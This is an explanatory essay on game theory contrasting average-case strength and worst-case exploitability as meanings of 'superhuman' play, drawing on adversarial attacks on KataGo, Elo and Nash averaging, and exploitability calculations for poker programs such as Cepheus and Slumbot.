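# Average-case strength and worst-case exploitability as two meanings of superhuman play

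## Two ways to say that a program plays better than people

Computer programs now play chess, Go and several kinds of poker better than the best people, and writers on artificial intelligence call such programs superhuman. The word can mean that a program beats the strongest human players, or that no opponent can reliably beat it, however carefully they prepare. A program can be superhuman in one sense but not the other, and Go and poker each provide an example.

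In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one. Lee later called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023). The open-source program KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo was. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an exploiter (an agent built to beat one fixed opponent) that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any professional. The exploiter itself played badly, ranking at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade, on a public Go server and losing to a novice on the research team. The network it attacked dated from 2022, and the KataGo project has since released stronger ones, including models with a new design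 in July 2026.

The poker program Cepheus has the opposite profile. It plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that a perfect opponent who knew exactly how Cepheus plays would win only 0.986 milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h) from it. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the larger of poker's two forced bets. Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for twelve hours a day over seventy years still could not show with 95% confidence that it has any weakness. But Cepheus is not especially good at punishing other players' mistakes. A perfect opponent would win 441 mbb/h from an older program, Hyperborean 2009, while Cepheus won 19.

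### Payoffs, best responses and the value of a game

Go and heads-up poker are both two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain equals the other's loss. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for choosing a move in every situation, possibly at random with fixed probabilities.

Go and chess are games of perfect information, because both players know everything that has happened so far. Poker is a game of hidden information (usually called "imperfect information" in the technical literature), because neither player sees the other's cards. A poker strategy therefore has to use the same rule for all deals that look the same to the player. Sound poker play also requires randomness, which perfect play in Go does not. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon learn what a bet means, so a sound strategy bluffs some of the time, with a fixed probability.

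Suppose that strategy a plays strategy b over and over. The expected payoff u(a, b) is the average amount that a wins per game, and it is negative if a loses on balance. The opponent's average is then −u(a, b). For a small game, the payoffs fit in a table M with a row for each move of one player and a column for each move of the other. The expected payoff is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the probability that this pair of moves comes up:

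u(a, b) = Σ a(i) · M(i, j) · b(j), over all moves i and j.

The best response to a is the strategy b that minimizes u(a, b), the payoff to a. The definition assumes that a is fixed and that the opponent knows it and can study it for as long as necessary. The payoff of a against its best response is therefore the worst result that a can expect against any opponent.

A cautious player would look for the strategy whose worst result is as good as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in these games the caution costs nothing. The most that one player can guarantee is also the least to which the other player can hold them:

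v = max over a of min over b of u(a, b) = min over b of max over a of u(a, b).

The game value v is the expected result when both sides play perfectly. It need not be zero. For example, Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer's advantage in heads-up limit hold'em is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. If the players take turns as dealer, this advantage cancels out and the value of the combined game is zero.

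A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In most games, it makes little sense to judge one strategy from such a pair separately, since it may be good only when paired with the other. In two-player zero-sum games, however, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out. We can therefore call a strategy an equilibrium strategy without specifying the opponent's strategy. It secures at least the game value, on average, against every opponent.

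Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability of a = v − min over b of u(a, b).

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other, but papers calculate it in different ways. The formula above applies to a single strategy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, add the shortfalls of both players' strategies, call the sum NashConv, and divide it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also averages over the two players. Mistaking the sum for the average gives an error of a factor of two.

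### Self-play, search and visits

KataGo learned Go by self-play, which means training on games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches by following promising continuations from the current position and evaluating the resulting positions with the network. It uses running averages of these evaluations to choose which continuations to explore next. The number of positions it examines is its number of visits. KataGo is most likely to play the moves it searched most.

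Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's output and its estimates better match the actual results of the games. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the next round of games provides better training data. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned this way, starting from random play and given only the rules.

KataGo plays better with more visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best humans somewhere above 128 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for later networks at 64 visits. Wang and colleagues got their figure by chaining together results between different programs and players. They say this method assumes transitivity (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X should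 beat Z), which their own exploiter violates.

Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to an equilibrium, and a process of this kind produced Cepheus. Two copies of an algorithm played each other repeatedly, and each shifted towards the actions that would have given it better results. Every round covered the whole game, and the full process took 200 computers about 68 days. Nobody can do this for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. A Go program trains only on the tiny share of them that comes up in its own games.

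The AlphaZero method can fall short of perfect play even in a much smaller game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained a program of this type on Connect Four and checked its moves against an exact solver. In 60 games against itself, the program chose an optimal move about 79% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game.

Kong and colleagues define perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. This is stricter than zero exploitability, because an equilibrium strategy may contain blunders in positions that its own moves prevent, and no opponent could profit from those blunders.

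### An example in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is the same for both players, so its value is 0.

Player A plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Player B, a weak player who plays scissors too often, uses 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player U plays each with probability one third. The table gives the average winnings per game from always making the same move against each player.

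| Move played every time | Against A | Against B | Against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

For example, playing paper against A wins the 60% of games in which A plays rock and loses the 20% in which A plays scissors, for an average score of +0.4 per game.

The column for B gives A's result against B. A plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, so it wins an average of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16 a game. U plays the three moves equally often and averages (0.4 − 0.4 + 0) / 3 = 0. A therefore ranks ahead of U by winnings from B.

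Ranking the players by exploitability reverses the order. The best response to A is to play paper every time, which wins 0.4 a game, so A's exploitability is 0.4. No strategy beats U on average, so its exploitability is 0, but U doesn't beat anyone on average either. Timbers and colleagues note that U only ties with a player who always chooses rock, although a child could work out how to beat that player.

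Which of the two players is better depends on the opponent. A is better against B, but U is better against an opponent who has studied both players and may choose any strategy. Against a mixed group of opponents, the answer depends on the mixture. If some opponents play like B and the others always play paper, A earns more than U when fewer than two in seven are paper players, and less when more are.

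The example is also a simple version of the Go result. A beats B, B beats the player who always chooses paper, and that player beats A, which makes the cycle non-transitive. A corresponds to KataGo, and the paper player corresponds to the exploiter, whose narrow strategy is useless except against the opponent it was made to beat. B corresponds to the novice, who beats the exploiter but would lose to KataGo.

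Exploitability can also hide differences in skill. The best response to B is to play rock every time, which wins 0.4 a game, so B is exactly as exploitable as A, even though A beats B. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, despite being a much better player.

### The two readings of "superhuman"

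With these terms the two meanings can be put more exactly.

In the average-case sense, a program is superhuman if it has a higher expected payoff than any human player would have against opponents drawn from a stated population, such as the world's leading professionals.

In the worst-case sense, a program is superhuman if its exploitability is so low that no opponent, human or machine, can reliably beat it, even one who knows its full strategy and has prepared only to play against it.

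The average-case reading depends on the population of opponents, and a different population may lead to a different conclusion, as it did for A and U. The worst-case reading needs a threshold for exploitability, because nobody expects a program for a game as large as Go to have an exploitability of exactly zero. A narrower version of the worst-case reading counts only human opponents. The 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* seems to use this version. The post appeared after a strong amateur had learned the exploiter's method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games.

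Readers of that post objected to its original wording, which described Go as no longer "solved". In game theory, solving a game usually means computing a strategy that secures at least the game value from the starting position against any opponent, which is different from beating people. Bowling and colleagues claim to have done this for limit hold'em, to within a margin too small to detect in a lifetime of play. No one has done it for Go, so even if a Go program were superhuman in the worst-case sense, no one could prove it.

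In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who helped lead the attack on KataGo, says his team has started to write "typically superhuman" instead of just "superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

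## Average-case strength: results against a population of opponents

Average-case strength is a strategy's expected result against opponents drawn from a stated population. The population is a list of opponents with a weight for each, equal to the share of games played against that opponent. If opponent k has weight w(k), and the weights add up to 1, then

average-case strength of a = Σ w(k) · u(a, k), over all opponents k.

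A convenient scoring for Go and chess is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The payoff u(a, k) is then an expected score between 0 and 1, and two equal players each expect 0.5. Scoring with +1, 0 and −1 would rank players in the same order.

The definition does not specify the population, which could be the thirty best professionals in the world or everyone who used a public Go server last month.

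### Match records

The simplest way to estimate average-case strength is to play games against members of the population and count the results. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in 2016 was a sample of five games against one person. A player wins at least four games out of five against an equally strong opponent about 19% of the time. The score was therefore good evidence that AlphaGo had reached top professional level, but weak evidence that it had surpassed that level. A later version won all three games of a 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

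ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook, has a longer record. Wang and colleagues note that it won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. A program with a true win rate of 86% would win 20 games in a row about 5% of the time, so ELF OpenGo's true rate could be somewhat below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be near 50%.

Wang and colleagues cite this record as part of their case that KataGo is superhuman. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after training for the equivalent of 513 days on one graphics processor, and its later networks trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days. The argument assumes that a program that beats ELF OpenGo would also beat the people ELF OpenGo beats.

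### Elo ratings

Rating systems make the same kind of assumption in a more exact form. The best known is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives each player a single number, R, and predicts the score of player A against player B from the difference:

E(A, B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, the system changes a player's rating by K · (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets the step size. The rating therefore rises if the player scores more than expected and falls if they score less.

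The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, meaning wins divided by losses. It gives A odds of 10^((R_A − R_B)/400) against B, which implies that odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A beats C) = odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C).

If A beats B three times out of four (odds of 3) and B beats C three times out of four, A must beat C nine times out of ten (odds of 9). This is stronger than ordinary transitivity, which requires only that A beat C more than half the time.

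When the assumption holds, Elo solves part of the population problem. Beating weak players earns few points, so a player cannot gain much by choosing easy opponents, and ratings from different sets of games can be put on one scale. Elo also makes small differences in strength easy to express. Wang and colleagues wrote an extra rule into KataGo to protect it from one of their attacks, and the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search. By the Elo formula, the rule lowered KataGo's rating by about 30 points.

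Chained estimates can also cover pairs of players who have never met. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used one to estimate when Go programs surpassed people. She does not treat AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie in May 2017 as proof that it was the better player. But that October, DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasoned that if the May version would win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half. This follows from the multiplication rule, since multiplying odds of 89 to 11 by odds of 11 to 89 gives 1, or even odds. The reasoning is sound if Go strength lies on a single scale, but none of those 100 games involved a human player.

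### How much search KataGo needs to pass the best people

Estimates of KataGo's human-level threshold depend on chains like this. Tseng and colleagues put it at 64 visits, and Wang and colleagues put it above 128. The first figure is for a network from the end of 2023, which had trained for at least a year longer than the network behind the second. A stronger network needs less search to reach the same level, which probably explains at least some of the difference.

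KataGo's level without search is less certain. Wang and colleagues describe the 2022 network in one place as competitive with top professionals and in another as comparable to a top-100 European player, which is a much lower standard. The number of visits needed for superhuman play also varies between programs. They estimate that, with 800 visits, the copy of AlphaZero attacked by Timbers and colleagues plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

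These uncertainties matter little for the main experiments. Wang and colleagues tested their exploiter against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is 32 times the higher threshold, and then at ten million. Tseng and colleagues ran one of their attacks at 512 visits, eight times the lower threshold.

### A claim based on a public ladder

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) is unusually explicit about what it means by superhuman play. Generals.io is an online strategy game. In the two-player version, each player commands a growing army and tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Players see only the squares near their own territory, so the game has hidden information, like poker. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, then had it play for two months on the game's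 public ladder, where a matchmaker assigns opponents.

They list four records and call them together "the sense in which we call the agent superhuman":

- The agent came first in all ten of the site's weekly standings during that period.
- It came first when they recalculated the ratings of all 14,616 players from the 173,776 ranked games of those two months.
- It won 946 of its own 1,147 rated games (82.5%), and clearly more than half against human opponents in every rating band.
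- It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

All four concern results against a population, and the agent's win rate depends on which part of that population it meets. It won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 on the site's scale and 70% against those rated 100 or more. The matchmaker gave it 346 games against the lower group and 158 against the higher one. A different matchmaker could have raised or lowered the same agent's overall win rate by several points.

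The recalculated ratings also depend on K, which sets how much each game changes a player's rating. With K set to 10, the agent led the next player by 154 Elo points, and Straka and colleagues put the chance that some other player is rated at least as high at 0.3%. With K set to 40, the lead was almost the same, at 156 points, but the chance rose to 25%, because at that setting each rating is based on about ten recent games and is noisier. They also rated the players with OpenSkill, which estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, and the agent again came first under every setting.

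The Elo model fits these results fairly well. A lead of 154 points predicts a score of about 71% against the nearest rival, and the agent won 74% and 64% of its games against the two top humans. The agent also beat an earlier learning program, zero v3, by 22 games to 1, and zero v3 had won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, a strong program with hand-written rules. The multiplication rule predicts that the agent should win about 96% of its games against Human.exe, and it won all 13. Thirteen games are too few to test the rule strictly, but the result is consistent with it.

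None of the four records includes an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent. The strongest human had 256 games to look for a weakness and still lost 74% of them. This is some evidence that the agent has no flaw that is easy to find by playing, but people also found no such flaw in KataGo until a program revealed one.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The handicap gave him a lead of about 17 points at the start, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

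The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and the organisers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course about the match, explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so the conditions were meant to give each side a roughly equal chance.

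Shin resigned the first game against KataGo after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the third by 11.5 points. His opening in the second game settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle of the board. 羊城晚报 comments that when a program starts a fight, human opponents assume it has already worked out the consequences, so the best players try to avoid fights and protect their handicap lead.

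The amateur who learned the exploiter's method beat KataGo without a handicap in 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin, who won later, the first human to defeat it. The amateur used a specific flaw in KataGo. Shin played sound Go from a lead of 17 points or more, which would let a perfect player beat any opponent, so his wins do not show that KataGo is exploitable in an even game.

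The match is more useful as an estimate of average-case strength. At these time limits, the gap between KataGo and the best human seems to be around two stones, although three games give only a rough figure. 信報 reports that Shin began the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, but he had lost the first game with the same handicap. The estimate probably came from a Go program, and such programs learn to estimate winning chances by playing against themselves. A person with the same lead against KataGo would win less often.

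### A cycle in which anyone can rank first

Elo and related rating systems work well when strength lies on a single scale, but in the Go attacks it does not. For example, suppose an exploiter A scores 0.97 against a strong program B, B scores 0.99 against an amateur H, and H scores 0.90 against A. The first score is close to the real exploiter's result against KataGo, and the other two are illustrative. Each player scores 0.5 against an opponent of the same type.

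The table shows each player's average-case strength in four different pools.

| Make-up of the pool | Exploiter A | Program B | Amateur H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% H, 10% A, 10% B | 0.23 | **0.85** | 0.49 |
| 80% B, 10% A, 10% H | **0.84** | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% H | 0.51 | 0.17 | **0.77** |
| One third of each | **0.52** | 0.51 | 0.47 |

For example, B's score in the first pool is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.845. Each of the three players ranks first in at least one pool. The first pool is the most realistic, since nearly everyone who plays Go is a person playing normal Go. If the pool contains only amateurs and exploiters, B stays first until exploiters make up 36% of it. An ordinary ladder would therefore rank B first, even if a few exploiters joined.

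Elo ratings do not remove the problem. If the three players meet each other equally often, the ratings that best fit the results are about 1,516 for A, 1,505 for B and 1,479 for H, taking 1,500 as the average. These ratings predict that A scores 55% against H, but A actually scores 10%. The multiplication rule is even further off. A's odds against B are about 32 and B's odds against H are 99, so the rule predicts that A beats H more than 99.9% of the time.

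### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) made two related criticisms of Elo in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Elo cannot represent cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives all three moves the same rating and predicts a score of 0.5 between any two of them. Its ratings also change when someone adds copies of an existing player to the pool.

The three Go players show how large this second effect can be. If another amateur who plays exactly like H joins them and all four meet equally often, the best-fitting ratings become about 1,590 for B, 1,480 for each amateur and 1,440 for A. The exploiter, A, falls from first place to last, although the win rates between the three types are unchanged.

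Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with this. The method lets the results themselves determine the weights in the pool:

1. Measure the win probability p for each pair of players and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Even players get 0, and a loss for one side is exactly a gain for the other.
2. Treat the table of log-odds as a new game, in which two people each choose a player from the list and receive that player's log-odds against the other's choice.
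3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a set of probabilities for choosing each player. If there are several, use the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
4. Score each player by its average log-odds against opponents drawn with those probabilities.

In the Go example, the log-odds are 3.48 for A against B, 4.60 for B against H and 2.20 for H against A. The equilibrium weights are 45% for A, 21% for B and 34% for H. A's score is 0.214 × 3.48 − 0.339 × 2.20, which is zero. B and H also score zero, so all three tie under Nash averaging.

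A second copy of H now changes nothing, because the two copies split the 34%. A very weak player who loses to all three would receive a weight of zero, so no one could improve their score by beating that player. The method's main attraction is that testers can add as many players to the pool as they like without distorting the result.

Nash averaging rates A and B equally, even though B is far more useful to anyone who wants a program that beats ordinary players. The result also still depends on who is in the pool, because the method gives most weight to the hardest opponents there but cannot find new ones. If A is missing, B gets all the weight and ranks first alone, with H far below it. Before anyone had trained an exploiter, Nash averaging would have ranked KataGo first in a pool of people and weaker programs, as Elo did.

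### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

If cycles were common only among weak players, champions and top programs could still rely on Elo. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued for something close to this in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to play as badly as possible. It is widest in the middle, where players have many different styles, and narrows again towards perfect play.

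"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures the width of a game at each level of skill by finding the equilibrium mixture among a set of strategies, removing the strategies it uses, and repeating the process with the rest. Each round produces a group of strategies at roughly one level, and a large group indicates many cycles. Across a range of real games, the groups tended to be largest at middling levels of skill and smaller near the top.

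An equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to anyone, so it cannot be part of a cycle, and a strategy very close to equilibrium can lose only by small margins. But this argument applies only to nearly perfect play, and a program can be far better than every human without being nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. The cycle between their exploiter, KataGo and amateur players contradicts this implication.

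## Exploitability: how much a perfect opponent would win

Exploitability depends on how a player does against one opponent, the best response, rather than a pool. Poker is a good game for measuring it because a weakness loses a certain number of chips per hand, not the whole game, so researchers can say how serious it is. Professionals consider 50 mbb/h a good win rate. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, because the two forced bets are worth 1,000 and 500 mbb and the players take turns making them.

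### Finding the best response in limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two hidden cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards, three after the first round of betting, one after the second and one after the third. A last round of betting follows. At each turn, a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the stronger cards win the pot. In the no-limit form, unlike the limit form, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

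The standard way to find a best response is to work backwards through the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of cards and bets. At the end of each sequence, the responder knows its own cards but not those of the player being tested. For each pair of cards that player might hold, the calculation multiplies the probability that the player's strategy would have reached this point with them by the amount the responder would win or lose. It adds up these products and passes the total back up the tree. Wherever the responder has a choice, the calculation keeps the action with the highest value. The total at the top is the amount a perfect opponent would win.

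Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so visiting each of them once would take ten years even at three billion states a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) found four ways to shorten this computation.

Their main speedup is possible because the opponent cannot see the responder's cards, and so plays the same way whatever the responder holds. The calculation can therefore work out the opponent's probabilities once for each sequence of bets and shared cards, and reuse them for all of the responder's up to 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

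They also sped up the comparison of cards at the end of a hand. Comparing every pair the responder might hold with every pair the opponent might hold takes more than a million steps. If the program sorts the pairs by strength, it can go through the list once, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent holds a weaker, equal or stronger pair. A small correction accounts for pairs that share a card. The sorted method ran 7.7 times faster.

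Treating deals with equivalent suits as one also makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. For example, the two of hearts is worth exactly as much as the two of spades until more cards appear. Finally, the game after the first three shared cards splits into 24,570 separate pieces, which different processors can solve at the same time. The whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

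In 2011 nobody knew the size of the dealer's advantage, but it cancels out when the players take turns as dealer. Johanson and colleagues therefore calculated the best response's winnings in each seat and averaged them. The result is exact apart from rounding error.

### How exploitable the early programs were

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, sets programs from research groups and hobbyists against each other. The table gives the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 event and their results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

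| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

All seven programs are much less exploitable than one that always calls (1,163 mbb/h) or always raises (3,698 mbb/h). But the competition results are a poor guide to their exploitability. Rockhopper finished ahead of Hyperborean.IRO, although a perfect opponent would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper. GGValuta and PULPO did about equally well against Rockhopper, but PULPO is exploitable for 162 mbb/h more.

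Beating professionals did not require low exploitability either. Polaris, the University of Alberta's program, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The 2008 version had five component strategies, each exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/h. The professionals did not have access to those strategies, however, and Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without full knowledge of a program was unlikely to win even the 135 mbb/h that a perfect opponent could win from Hyperborean.

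Most of these programs were exploitable because their makers could not solve the whole game. They grouped similar cards, solved the resulting smaller game, and used its solution in the real one. In limit hold'em, finer groups consistently made the programs less exploitable, although earlier experiments on a toy game had shown that finer groups can make a program more exploitable.

Longer training with the same groups did not always help. The program's exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly for billions of further training rounds, even as the program kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting.

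### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em without grouping different cards together. After 1,579 rounds of self-play, they calculated the exact exploitability of their program, Cepheus, as 0.986 mbb/h. The exploitability of Alberta's competition programs had fallen from 298 mbb/h in 2007 to 106 in 2011, and a research program had reached 37 in 2012.

They describe the game as "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution secures the game value from the starting position but not necessarily from every legal position. The computer scientist Victor Allis introduced this distinction. They add "essentially" because a perfect opponent could still win 0.986 mbb/h, an edge too small to detect reliably in a lifetime of perfect play.

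Their calculation assumes 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years. The number of hands is

n = 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000.

The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The average over n hands has a standard deviation of 5/√n, which is 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/h. A normally distributed quantity falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value about one time in 20. This gives a threshold of

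1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb/h.

If a strategy's exploitability is below the threshold, even a perfect opponent has at least a one-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues round the threshold down to 1 mbb/h, and Cepheus's exploitability is just below that.

By the same numbers, the criterion is modest. Over a lifetime, the perfect opponent expects to win about 60,500 big blinds from Cepheus, with a standard deviation of about 39,200. They would finish behind in about 6% of lifetimes, and in about 46% they would win enough to pass a one-sided statistical test at the 95% level.

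The criterion also assumes a human pace. A computer playing a thousand hands a second would finish 61 million hands in 17 hours. None of this affects the figure of 0.986, which was calculated rather than measured in play.

One of the Polaris strategies from 2008 was exploitable for 235 mbb/h. By the same formula, a perfect opponent would need only about 1,200 hands to reach the threshold, or six hours at the same pace. The professionals who played Polaris were therefore very far from playing a best response.

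### Local best response

Calculating exploitability exactly is not feasible for no-limit hold'em. Because players can choose their bet sizes, the game has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 for the limit game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed a test called local best response, which takes much less computation.

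Local best response is an exploiter that needs no training. It does need access to the victim's strategy, so that it can look up how often the victim would fold, call or raise with any given cards. It does not see which cards the victim actually holds. It plays each hand as follows:

1. At the start, treat every pair of hidden cards that the victim could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the victim, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the victim would take this action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
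3. Work out the value of calling. Assume that nobody bets again, go through all the shared cards that could still come, and find the chance w of winning. The value is w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.
4. Work out the value of each raise on a fixed list of sizes. Find the chance f that the victim folds immediately. Then update the probabilities for the case in which the victim stays in, find the new chance w′ of winning, and again assume that the betting stops. The value of raising by r is f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + r) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + r)].
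5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is above zero.

For example, suppose the victim is equally likely to hold strong, middling or weak cards. It bets 90% of the time with strong cards and 30% of the time with the others. After it bets, the probabilities that it holds strong, middling or weak cards are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The exploiter's cards lose to strong cards and beat the other two groups, so w is 0.4. If the pot is now 200 chips and calling costs 100, calling is worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 chips.

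Now suppose the victim would fold all of its middling and weak cards and half of its strong ones to a raise of 200. Then f is 0.7, and w′ is 0 because only strong cards remain. Raising is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = 50 chips, which is better than calling, so the exploiter bluffs because the victim folds too often.

The estimate of exploitability is the exploiter's average winnings over many hands. Apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound, because no legal strategy can win more on average than the best response. The true figure may be much higher. Local best response considers only one action at a time, so it misses any plan that needs several bets.

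Lisý and Bowling show how much exploitability local best response can miss, using the example of a player who always calls in a game where each side has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average gain of 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response gains only 34 because it bets everything as soon as it is more likely than not to win, even if later cards could spoil its hand.

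When the exploiter had to check and call through the first two rounds, it won 49 big blinds a hand, and when it could bet only in the last round, it won the full 50. Giving the exploiter fewer options can therefore produce a better estimate, so testers try several settings and report the highest result.

### What the test found

In the 2016 computer poker competition, the three best no-limit programs finished almost level, with a margin of less than 24 mbb/h in every match between them. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two older Hyperborean programs from Alberta. They did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

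The table shows how much local best response won against three of these programs under different settings, and against an experimental program called Full Cards. In the last two columns, local best response only checked and called during the first two rounds.

| Victim | Fold and call only | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | 56 betting options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
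| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All of the competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/h under at least one setting, over four times as much as they would lose by folding every hand. The exploiter won at least 400 mbb/h from each without ever betting. Act1 was the least exploitable by this test, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. The figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so a better exploiter could reverse the order of the two programs.

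Most of these losses came from grouping cards together. The exploiter won nearly as much using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs had almost certainly prepared for, as it did using the longer list of bets.

Full Cards does not group cards, but its makers solved the game with only the four actions in the third column. Against an opponent limited to those actions, its exploitability is 90 mbb/h, which the researchers could calculate exactly. Local best response lost 536 mbb/h when limited to the same four actions. It won 2,403 with other bet sizes available, because Full Cards treats any bet outside its solution as the nearest size included in it. A poor result for local best response is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, unless the test included bets outside the program's solution.

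### DeepStack and Libratus

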